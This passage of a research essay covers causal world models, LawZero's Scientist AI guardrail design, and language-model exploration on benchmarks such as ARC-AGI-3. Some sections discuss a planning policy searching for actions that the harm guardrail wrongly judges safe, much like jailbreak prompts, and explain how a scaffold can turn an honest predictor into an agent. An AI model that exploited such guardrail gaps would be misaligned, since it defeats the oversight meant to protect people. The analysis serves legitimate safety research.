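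One system had four objects in a ring. An action pushed one object, and the effect then spread to its neighbours. One type of model had to route each action to a single variable, and it chose an irrelevant one in every test case. Its prediction error was nearly three times that of an ordinary model, which was some sign of the mistake. But the most accurate model in the comparison had no component that represented where an action enters the system, so its low error was not evidence that it had found the right place.

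The results from PushT are clearer. Four models had overall prediction errors within about 2% of one another, but the one trained only on what happened after the recorded actions predicted effects on the irrelevant variables about 9,000 times as large as those predicted by the best of the four. Its squared error for the position of the pusher, the only thing the action directly controls, was six times as large. That was an error of about two pixels instead of one, so the fault was real but small in this task.

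The time between observations also matters. In another simulated ring, Resani and Shi varied how many steps an effect spread between one observation and the next. The error in predicting the next observation hardly changed (0.0103 to 0.0105), but the score for identifying which object directly affects which fell from 0.999 to 0.337, where 1 is perfect. If a gauge upstream and a gauge in town both rise between two readings, the engineer cannot tell whether the water passed the upstream gauge on its way to the town or reached the two places separately. A planner needs to know this to predict whether blocking the channel at the upstream gauge would protect the town.

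Their remedy is to save the complete state of the simulator, run it forward once with the action and once with a reference action such as doing nothing, and train the model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. In PushT, this lowered the error in predicted effects by 28% compared with a model that saw the same simulated runs without the direct comparison. The gain depended on the actions used in training. Predictions of the block's movement became about 3% worse on actions drawn at random.

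Better predictions of effects did not produce a better planner. Retraining an existing PushT model in this way cut its planning success from 94% to 54%, and the comparison model fell almost as far, to 58%. Another version, which left the original model intact and only added a correction, succeeded on 87.7% of 600 attempts, compared with 87.8% without the correction. One possible reason is that the original model, trained by watching, was already accurate enough about the actions that matter in this task.

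The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. The dam's engineer cannot repeat a day with a different action, which limits what even a perfect experiment can show. Yang and colleagues show that real data can determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how often the switch would cause harm in a particular case. Suppose opening the gate lowers the risk of a flood from 32% to 16%. The figures would be the same whether it prevented half of the floods and caused none, or prevented all of them and caused new floods on another 16% of days.

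This doesn't affect the choice of gate setting, because the planner only needs the totals. But it matters for a guardrail that estimates whether an action would *cause* harm, if "cause" means that the harm would not have happened otherwise.

### Where records do identify effects

Defenders of transfer can reply that in many settings the records contain everything that influenced the actors. In their position paper on evaluating world models, Yu and colleagues accept this for fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups, provided that people also tried the relevant actions. It also holds for board games, where both players choose their moves from what they see on the board. The assumption is much less safe for driving, medicine or management, where people act on a glance, a tone of voice or a telephone call that the records may miss. Yu and colleagues conclude that in such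 open-world settings, developers must carry out the actions to measure a model's errors in predicting their effects.

Software logs are a favourable case, because a program's inputs are often on record and its actions have exact definitions. Song and Cai use such logs to find out which components of a system affect one another, and report the clearest gains for agents that use structured tools. They prove that the chance of missing a real link shrinks exponentially with the number of relevant trials. With 20 links, and a 40% chance that any one trial reveals a given link, 15 trials per link are enough to find them all with 95% probability. However, their rule accepts a link after a single success, and the guarantee doesn't cover false links. The rule also treats every logged action as an intervention, which is wrong if whoever triggered the action knew something the log omits.

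Records from varied actors can help even when each actor had private information. Suppose the dam has a second crew that opens the gate on 95% of rainy days and 50% of dry ones, and a rota assigns the crews without regard to the weather. This crew opens the gate more often than the first (72.5% of days instead of 50%), and the town floods slightly less often on its shifts (17.3% instead of 18.4%). Comparing crews instead of days therefore correctly shows that opening the gate reduces flooding. But the estimated reduction is about 5 percentage points, when the true average is 16, because the crews differ mainly on dry days, when the gate matters little. The comparison also works only if the crews differ in nothing else that affects floods. Nam and colleagues add that even with a mixture of actors, it can be hard to tell whether the data cover the situations a planner will reach.

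The data a model learns from by watching can include experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation on records of an expert. In each episode, the expert faced a new system of five linked variables. It first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training systems, but it was an important cause of E in the tests. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward.

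This is good evidence that watching can teach a general method for finding out what actions cause. The agent still had to intervene in each new system to learn the effects of actions there, because observing the system was not enough. The training data were also unusually clean, since the expert used no information that the agent lacked and tried every variable.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, when its prompt included worked examples of experiments with explanations. Explanations also helped agents learn from records in which the relevant causes always occurred together, so the actions and outcomes alone could not separate them. This matters for predictors trained on human writing because people often write down their reasons. If the dam's logbook said "opened early, storm warning by telephone", the common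 cause would no longer be hidden.

Text also contains the results of other people's experiments. A predictor trained on the results of a sound drug trial can predict what giving the drug would do without having tested it, and the same is true in much of engineering and computing. It still has to determine whether the results apply to the case at hand, and there may be no record of a test of the dam's unused tunnel.

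## What must be added to a system that holds probabilities over theories but no actions?

Suppose the dam's engineer can't tell which of the two worlds with identical records is real: the one with the telephone calls, where opening the gate lowers the risk of a flood from 32% to 16%, or the one with the coin tosses, where it raises the risk from 9.6% to 27.2%. A Bayesian system does not have to choose between them. It holds a *posterior over theories*, which is a probability for each rival explanation after seeing the data D, and it answers a question by averaging over the theories T:

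P(flood | do(a)) = Σ_T P(T | D) · P(flood | do(a), T).

If it gives each theory a probability of 50%, the predicted risk is 21.6% with the gate open and 20.8% with it closed. If general knowledge about rivers raises the probability of the telephone theory to 60%, the predicted risk becomes 20.5% with the gate open and 23.0% with it closed, so opening the gate is now the better choice.

The system ranked two actions although nobody built it to act. It could do this because each theory covers what happens when someone sets the gate, and because a person asked about both settings and compared the answers. LawZero's Scientist AI is a design for such a system, so it is a good case for working out what else an agent would need.

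### Scientist AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a system with a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. To keep its answers from steering events, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. But a forecast made this way will be wrong about the real world if people act on it.

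In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical specification that takes a different approach to this problem. It is still a design on paper. They do not test a trained system, and they describe the preparation of the training data only as a set of requirements. The main parts are these:

- *Statements* are sentences in natural language, mathematics or code that are either true or false, such as a sentence about rain in Montreal on a given date. Each theory is a causal model, in effect a program that says which statements depend on which others and how.
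- The *Predictor* takes a context x and a statement y and returns one number, Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. It is *stateless*, which means that its answer depends only on the current query and that it keeps no memory of earlier ones.
- The *Explainer* proposes unobserved statements that might bear on a query, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor judges how likely each one is, and the system averages over them.
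- The *scaffold* calls the Predictor and decides what to release to the user.
- The *guardrail* is the Predictor again, this time estimating whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of how these parts work together. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the 55% figure and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

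The guardrail's exact test compares two interventions, releasing the answer and withholding it. It takes the logarithm of the odds of harm in each case and blocks the answer if the difference reaches a set threshold. For instance, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds, so the logarithms differ by 1.1.

The Predictor is supposed to have no goals because its training signal would depend only on a fixed set of past data, never on what happened after it released an answer. Bengio and colleagues add that a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They imagine a harm that requires 10,000 such errors, 100 for each of 100 users. If 1% of otherwise comparable Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an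 illustration, since real errors are not independent.

### Does the design represent actions?

A system that only judges sentences might seem to have no way of representing actions. The 2025 idea of answering as if the system had no effect does leave out the one action the system takes, which is to release an answer. The 2026 specification includes it. The Predictor must correctly answer queries of the form

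Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)),

which give the probability of y if the scaffold released the number q. Such an intervention may change the Predictor's view of the future but not of the past. This matches the remedy for self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues proposed. A system that forecasts a flood must not take its own forecast as evidence that it has been raining.

The specification needs these queries because a forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose the dam's staff open the gate whenever the system reports a flood risk above 20%. As before, the true risk in the rainy season is 16% with the gate open and 32% with it closed. If the system reports 32%, the staff open the gate and the risk falls to 16%. If it reports 16%, they leave the gate closed and the risk is 32%. Any number the system reports will therefore be wrong. The specification lets the scaffold release the number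 that comes closest to being correct, in this case just above 20%.

Suppose instead that a report above 20% makes the staff flee, so that nobody opens the gate, while a lower one makes them stay and open it. Reports of 32% and 16% would then both be correct. The scaffold has to pick one, and its choice determines whether the gate opens. Bengio and colleagues allow it to pick the one with less predicted harm.

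This scaffold already contains a small planner, because it compares two options by their predicted consequences and chooses the better one. Bengio accepted a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he called the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing" because it makes a yes-or-no decision with the single goal of avoiding harm.

The 2026 design does represent actions, although parts of that representation are unfinished. The formal language in the specification does not yet include queries with do(·), which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. In LawZero's March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactual questions accurately an open problem. The formal requirement also covers only the system's own answers. The causal models should in principle handle other actions, such as a gate setting or an email, in the same way, but their accuracy depends on whether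 the data identify the effects of those actions.

### What a correct representation of actions is worth

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) measures how much a planner gains when the way its model handles actions is corrected. The experiments used simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables linked by random cause-and-effect relations. In about half of the training steps, an action set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. Because the actions were random, no hidden cause could distort their apparent effects, so the study separates the representation of actions from the problem of the telephone calls.

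In each test, a planner received six candidate actions. It simulated each for three steps with a learned model, rejected those predicted to push a safety variable past its limit, and chose the most useful of the rest. If none looked safe, it did nothing. Madapathi scored the planners by their *excess violations*, on a scale where 0 is the violation rate of a planner with the true simulator and 1 is the rate of a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

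The correction worked from outside the model and needed no retraining. For the dam, it would amount to forecasting the next hour with no action, overwriting the gate's position in the forecast with the chosen setting, and continuing the simulation from there. The only extra knowledge required is which variables an action sets. With 10 variables, the excess violations were:

| Model used by the planner | As trained | With the correction |
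|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Simpler network | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Causal model with learned internal variables | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the recurrent network and the transformer, the correction closed about 45% of the gap to the best model. It helped more when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. In those cases, it lowered the transformer's score from 0.55 to 0.37. The rest of the gap came from errors in predicting how effects spread through the system, and even the best model did much worse than the true simulator.

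The causal model with learned internal variables did badly because it applied an action meant for, say, the fifth observed variable to its own fifth internal variable, and nothing in training made the two correspond. Learned variables don't always do this badly, since a version of the same model that was free to keep every possible causal link scored 0.35 without any correction.

In Scientist AI, sentences name the variables, so a sentence about an action, such as opening gate two, refers to something definite. Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained Predictor would give the sentence its intended meaning, and they say that anyone who builds the system should test this assumption.

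Madapathi's single-author study is small, and it favours causal models because its environments, all synthetic, follow the same kind of equations as the winning model. It corrects an earlier version that reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. Madapathi withdrew that claim after re-examination showed that the causal model in that version had learned no causal links.

Still, the study gives some idea of how large this obstacle is. When people know exactly which variables an action sets, as with a gate or a database field, they can easily supply the missing representation, and this removes part of the error. It is much harder to specify which variables an action like emailing the mayor sets.

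### What is still missing

The 2025 paper warned that someone could misuse the system by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and reporting back what followed each action. The 2026 Predictor is harder to misuse this way because it can't answer an open question about what to do. It only returns the probability of a statement that someone else has written.

Something therefore has to supply the candidate actions. For the dam this is easy, because the manual lists the gate settings. A system that acts by writing has too many possible messages to list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word messages, and almost all of them are useless. The Explainer does propose statements, but its task is to find ones that explain the data, not ones that would achieve a goal.

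Imitation could partly fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor close to its target would keep an ordinary language model's information about which word comes next. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the Predictor also contains a good guess about what a person would propose. Those proposals would have the limits of imitation already described.

The design also needs a component that translates a sentence such as "gate two is half open at six o'clock" into a signal to a motor, and checks that the gate moved. In software this is often the easiest part, since programs accept written commands with exact definitions. It is harder with robots, and the planners in the WorldArena tests needed a separate network for this step.

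A stateless Predictor retains nothing between queries. The scaffold can put the history into the context of each query, and the specification allows the guardrail's context to include a history of past queries. The record of a day at the dam fits easily, but the record of a project that lasts months may not, because the specification limits the length of a query. The system therefore needs a way to select which facts to keep.

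The record must also mark which actions the system chose, so that the Predictor does not treat them as evidence about the weather. Bengio and colleagues count statelessness as a safeguard because some harmful strategies need memory that lasts between queries, so an outside record weakens that safeguard.

A simple goal such as "the town is dry on Sunday" is easy to supply, because the Predictor can estimate its probability under each plan, as it can for any other statement. The dam's actual goals are harder to supply, because someone has to decide how much electricity is worth a 1% risk of flooding.

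Stating a goal that stays harmless under powerful optimization is harder still. Bengio and colleagues remark that defining harm well enough to withstand such optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". Their guardrail can use an imperfect definition because it only blocks answers and does not pursue a goal. A crude goal is also enough for someone who steals the system and doesn't care about side effects. Specifying a goal is therefore much harder for a developer who wants a safe agent than for someone who wants any agent.

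### How large is the search?

The last missing part is a procedure for finding a good plan among the possible ones. Suppose the dam has five gate settings and the operators choose one every hour for a day. The number of plans is

5²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶.

If the Predictor could score a million plans a second, it would need about 1,900 years to score them all. There are even more plans that react to the gauges.

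This problem is regular enough to be easier than the number suggests. If a thousand water levels captured everything relevant about the reservoir, dynamic programming would have to value only 5 × 1,000 × 24 = 120,000 combinations of setting, level and hour. Comparing the five settings each hour takes only 120 queries a day, though each answer still depends on who controls the gates afterwards.

How hard the search is thus depends on how much structure the problem has and whether anyone has found it. Engineers have studied reservoirs for a long time and know which quantities to track, but nobody has a comparable summary of the state of a company or a scientific project. To plan for either of those, a planner needs good proposals and a good way to judge unfinished plans, much as a chess program does. Having a probability for each statement does not by itself provide a way to choose which statements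 to ask about.

A thorough search also requires more accuracy from the Predictor than ordinary questions do. If the Predictor badly overrates only one plan in a million, it overrates 60 billion of 6 × 10¹⁶ plans, and a search for the highest score is likely to end on one of them. Bengio and colleagues show that overconfident answers become rare with more training, provided that the Predictor approaches the correct posterior on the queries it receives in use. A planner that searches for high scores changes which queries the Predictor receives, so accuracy on users' ordinary questions would be weak evidence that this condition holds.

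### Bengio's plan for an agent

LawZero intends to build an agent after it has built the guardrail. In the 80,000 Hours interview published in May 2026, Wiblin recalled an old criticism that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, would be too easy to turn into an agent by asking it about each action in turn. Bengio agreed that the plan is basically to do this while preserving the safety of the original predictor.

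The main danger Bengio described is that a policy trained separately from the guardrail may search so hard that it finds actions the guardrail wrongly judges safe, much as users find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. In his remedy, the system would estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. Developers would also use one network as both policy and guardrail, answering different kinds of question, and train it so that the policy does not exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain.

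Wiblin also asked whether such a system would be incompetent in practice. He pointed out that a year or two earlier, language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed much extra training to become useful. Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn from records of any agent's actions and their results, so it would not have to act itself to collect them. He thus accepts that a predictor needs data about actions, but the records he relies on may have the gaps described in the previous section. Two separate questions are how much further training an agent would need and whether a predictor can choose its own experiments.

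Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the best current systems, more than LawZero can afford, and said it "might take more years than months". These estimates cover more than converting a predictor into an agent. A predictor that knows as much as the best current systems would presumably need frontier-scale training even if no one made it an agent, and the time estimate is for an agent with strong safety guarantees. Someone who stole a finished predictor would not have to train it and could ignore the safety guarantees.

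### What the guarantees leave out

In the interview, Bengio said that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety would also give guarantees for the agent. The specification that followed in July does not contain that result, and it does not cover misuse or agents built on the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold can make the whole system agentic even if the Predictor is not.

Some of the difficulties already appear in the guardrail, which compares releasing an answer with withholding it. This works if doing nothing is safe. At a dam in a storm, doing nothing can flood the town, so an agent needs another safe default, which somebody has to work out.

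Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail allows 24 hourly actions, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1. If the increases add, the odds rise elevenfold over the day, and a 1% risk becomes 10%. The specification says developers would have to establish how the risks of single decisions combine, but it does not give a method.

How developers add competence also matters. They can add a planner, a memory and a goal outside the Predictor without affecting the argument about its training. But if they train the Predictor on the results of its own actions, that argument no longer applies, because training would then reward it for the effects of its outputs. Bengio and colleagues say this would reintroduce the pressure their design is meant to exclude.

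Critics doubt that the distinction between predictor and agent can be relied on so heavily. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that people can easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident, since the oracle's answers only have to affect the world in some consistent way, even without a feedback loop. Another made the stronger claim that a system is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice.

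A defender of the distinction replied that powerful agents are a concern because they select their outputs to cause an outcome. If people responded differently, the agent would change its outputs to get the same result. An oracle selects its answers for their truth, regardless of how people respond, at least setting aside forecasts that affect what they predict.

This is a good reply to the stronger claim, but it applies only to the oracle. Suppose a scaffold sets the dam's gates to whichever positions give the town the best chance of staying dry. If the staff closed gate two whenever the scaffold opened it, and the Predictor was given this information, the probabilities would change and the scaffold would try another gate. The combined system would then respond to interference as an agent does, even though the Predictor's probabilities were all still honest estimates. The defender conceded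 something close to this, writing that a scaffold in a feedback loop with its environment could in principle easily produce dangerous agency.

The critics' argument shows that a crude agent is easy to make, but it is weaker evidence of how good that agent would be. One commenter observed in 2025 that scaffolding alone worked to some extent but produced poor agents. Today's agents are far better, but developers have also trained them to act, so their performance doesn't show how good an agent scaffolding alone can produce.

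## Can a predictor find out what it does not know?

Bengio expects Scientist AI to learn about actions from records of what other agents did and what followed. But nobody has ever opened the dam's old diversion tunnel, so there is no record of what happens when someone does. *Exploration* means choosing an action for what it will reveal, even though another action currently looks better.

Suppose 100 storms are coming. In each one the staff can use either the gates or the tunnel, and they score a point if the town stays dry. The gates keep it dry 60% of the time. The tunnel has a fixed success rate between 0 and 1, and the engineer's model treats every value as equally likely, so the model gives the tunnel a 50% chance of working the first time. This forecast is calibrated, since half of many such untested tunnels would work on their first trial.

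A system that always takes the better immediate bet compares 60% with 50%, uses the gates in every storm and scores 60 points on average. Now suppose that ten trials would reveal the tunnel's exact rate. The trials earn 5 points on average, one fewer than the gates would have earned. For the other 90 storms, the staff use the tunnel if its rate θ is above 0.6 and the gates otherwise, which earns on average

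0.6 × 0.6 + ∫₀.₆¹ θ dθ = 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68

points per storm. The total is 5 + 90 × 0.68 = 66.2 points.

Ten real trials would only give an estimate of the rate. But if the staff switch to the tunnel permanently after at least seven successes in ten, they still score 65.3 points on average. The greedy system loses about five points even though none of its forecasts is wrong.

### What a trial is worth

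The model's posterior is enough to calculate the *value of information*, which is the average score of the best choice after seeing a result, minus the score of the best choice without it. After one successful trial, the tunnel's expected rate rises to 2/3, which is better than the gates' 0.6. After a failure it falls to 1/3, and the staff go back to the gates. The two results are equally likely, so each later storm scores 0.633 points on average instead of 0.6. One trial lowers the expected score by 0.1 points during that storm and raises it by 3.3 over the 99 later storms.

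*Expected information gain* leaves the points out and measures how far a result is likely to move the system's beliefs about the theories θ:

IG(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · KL( P(θ | do(a), o) ‖ P(θ) ).

The sum runs over the possible results o of action a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures, in bits, the change from the old beliefs to the new ones. Opening the tunnel for the first time yields 0.28 bits on average. Using the gates again yields none, even though each result is uncertain, because their success rate is already known.

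Information gain can be a poor guide to what is worth learning. If the tunnel's rate were between 0 and 0.5, a trial would still yield information, but no result could make the tunnel the better choice, so the trial would have no value.

A predictor that returns only one probability per query can still support this, because a further query can show whether there is anything to learn. It gives 50% for both the tunnel and a fair coin, although there is nothing to learn about the coin. But given a first success, the probability of a second is 2/3 for the tunnel and still 1/2 for the coin. Scientist AI's Predictor accepts a context with every query, so a scaffold could put imagined results into the context and use the answers to calculate what a trial is worth.

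The obstacle is computation. A first trial is worth more if a second can follow it, so the best plan has to look ahead to what the staff will believe after each result. Let s and f be the tunnel's successes and failures so far, and n the number of storms left. The best achievable score is

V(s, f, n) = max{ 0.6n, p·[1 + V(s+1, f, n−1)] + (1 − p)·V(s, f+1, n−1) }, with p = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

The first entry is the score for returning to the gates for good, and the second is the score for trying the tunnel once more. A computer can quickly calculate this for all 5,050 combinations of successes and failures. With ten untested tunnels, there are more than 10²² combinations.

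Some problems have shortcuts. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that if the options are independent and future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, a planner can score each option separately and pick the highest. At a real dam the options are not independent, because opening one tunnel changes the water level for all the others. If the posterior covers thousands of causal theories, the planner also has to recompute it for every imagined result. AIXI cannot be run, partly because it does all of this exactly.

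Practical systems instead use rules that need little computation. The *upper confidence bound* rule adds a bonus to each option's average result and shrinks the bonus as that option is tried more. *Thompson sampling* draws one theory at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Either rule takes a few lines of code, so someone with a good predictor could add it from outside. They could then put the trial results in the context of later queries, which would leave the Predictor's training data fixed, as the safety argument for Scientist AI requires.

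### Beliefs that experience never corrects

The value of a trial depends on the prior, and some priors make a planner reject a valuable trial forever, as AIXI's false theory about gate two did. Suppose the dam's model gives two theories a probability of 50% each. In one, the tunnel would keep the town dry in 90% of storms. In the other, opening the tunnel would wreck the dam, and the town would flood in every storm from then on. Over 100 storms, the expected score is 45 points with the tunnel and 60 with the gates, so the planner uses the gates.

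Both theories make the same predictions about the gates, so after a thousand storms each still has a probability of 50%. If the tunnel is safe, the planner loses 30 points in every 100 storms, while its forecasts of what it sees stay perfectly calibrated. A longer horizon does not help, because the possible gain and loss grow in proportion. The planner would open the tunnel only if the probability of ruin were below one third.

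*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this problem is general. For almost any computable policy, however poor, the paper constructs a *dogmatic prior* under which AIXI follows that policy forever, as long as the policy keeps some prospect of reward. The prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including the true one, but it gives most of its weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy and give no reward after it first deviates. Since the agent never deviates, its experience fits those environments as well as it fits the true environment.

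It is hard for a planner to tell this kind of dogma from prudence. If opening the tunnel really would wreck the dam, the cautious planner is right, and Thompson sampling would be a disaster because it would probably open the tunnel within a storm or two. Evidence from other sources, such as construction drawings or the history of similar tunnels, is safer than a trial. A predictor trained on human writing has a lot of such evidence, so it should need fewer dangerous trials than AIXI.

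### Do language models explore?

A language model that chooses its own actions explores only if its training or its reasoning leads it to. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's open Gemma 2 models with a written version of the tunnel problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model pressed one of 10 or 20 buttons with different average payoffs. The prompt included all its earlier presses and rewards.

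With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds and kept to the best one they had found. In 87% of cases the model's written reasoning was correct, but even then 64% of its presses were on the best-looking button so far. Some of those presses were surely right, since the best-looking button is sometimes the best one. But the models left so many buttons untried that they often settled without having tried the best one. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards made them explore more, though still less than they should have.

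Newer models did poorly too. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) tests models on three search tasks that contain deliberate traps. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by querying its height at one position after another. The curve has many moderate hills and a single high, narrow peak. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum height, while a simple program that spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found reached 94%. With 48 queries, the program reached 97%, while GPT-5 fell to 72%.

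GPT-5 ran without extended reasoning, but reasoning may not have helped. When JafariRaviz and colleagues turned it on for the smaller GPT-5 mini, its score with 36 queries fell from 85% to 61%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs raised the models' scores. The paper proves that this can't help an ideal searcher on these tasks, so the models' searching was far from ideal. However, the people who built the traps also wrote the simple program, so the comparison shows that models explore too little where exploration helps, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

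*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating exploration from planning. In one of its four environments, the model has to turn on every light in a network where switching one light may flip others according to hidden logical rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 44% of attempts, and people in 82%. When the prompt included the hidden rules, the leading models solved nearly every task. They could plan when given the rules but often failed to discover them through exploration.

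An analysis of 47 failed Gemini runs supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues found limited exploration in 38 of them, memory problems in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and an inability to plan in only 2. A run could have more than one of these faults. The gap between Gemini and people varied by task. In one about running a power grid, Gemini succeeded in 30% of attempts and people in 25%.

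Training a model to complete tasks can make it explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed models in three text games without a task and told them to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. They then measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions each model discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, discovered 28.5% before reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, and 18.8% after it. The larger Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.2% to 12.6%, and after training it typically stopped exploring within a dozen steps.

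Training a model to act does not always have this effect. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained extensively for agent work, discovered 89.5%. Ye and colleagues also trained the small models with occasional rounds that rewarded discovery. This raised Qwen3-4B's average success on ordinary tasks from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the model could explore before it received the task.

They also gave each model's exploration notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks. Claude's notes raised Qwen's success by 8.6 points, while Qwen's own notes lowered it by 2.2 because shallow exploration filled the prompt with unhelpful material. One system can therefore explore for another, which matters for a predictor that does not explore at all.

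### From below 1% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which exploration is a large part of the task. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

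The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score that penalises blind trial and error by comparing the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number people needed. Thinking does not count as an action. The designers also ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that luck alone would not win any level after the first. People can solve all the games, but leading AI models scored below 1% in March.

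ARC Prize then went through 160 recordings of two new models, with their written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures:

- The models noticed what an action did but did not turn it into a rule they could use. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw within six steps that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket and then pour, to reproduce a target picture.
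- They mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted actions on that theory.
- They won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing, wrongly, that a click teleported its character. It carried the mistake into the next level and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right one but kept returning to others. These are failures of prediction as much as of action, because a model with a false theory of a game can't predict what the next key will do.

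Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize calls the scaffold that connects a model to the games a *harness*. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
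| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder reported the other two July scores, and Faisal (2026) reported the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI described its improvement in July as a tripling, so the 38.3% probably comes from a different set of games than the 7.8%.

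The company settings keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and use *compaction*, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the bucket game with these settings, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

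For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Across six levels of reasoning effort, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's settings.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software around the model. This objection is partly fair, since changing that software raises the same model's score by 37 points. But the new software helps because it stops discarding what the model has already worked out. It contains no knowledge of the games and makes no plans. The result is therefore relevant to Scientist AI's stateless Predictor, which would depend entirely on its scaffold for memory.

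It also casts some doubt on the earlier studies, because some of what looked like a lack of curiosity may have been forgetting. The standard prompts in OdysseyArena likewise left out the model's reasoning from previous steps, and 27 of the 47 failed runs showed memory problems. In *Failing to Explore*, condensing the history at regular intervals improved the models' results.

### How Astra solved the games

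Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An AI model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person does. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more trials than people even once they could finish the games.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. For each game, it wrote a symbolic world model and a plan in its own compact shorthand, covering the positions of objects, the rules for how they interact and the order of the moves still to make. In one note it recorded where to click to lengthen or turn each part of a mechanism, and in another it listed three changes of length to make in sequence.

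In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. So it had built a simulator of the game, a planner that used the simulator, and a check on the simulator's accuracy.

The games are a favourable setting for this kind of exploration. They are deterministic, so pressing a key once shows exactly what it does in that position, whereas opening the tunnel once yields only about a quarter of a bit of information. Nothing changes until the player acts, and a mistake only means taking some extra actions, so the dilemma behind dogmatic priors, where a trial might ruin everything, hardly arises. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the complexity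 of the real world, and it does not call Astra a general intelligence.

Even so, the benchmark is no longer very hard for AI systems. The winner of a competition for open-source systems that run offline scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release a successor in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

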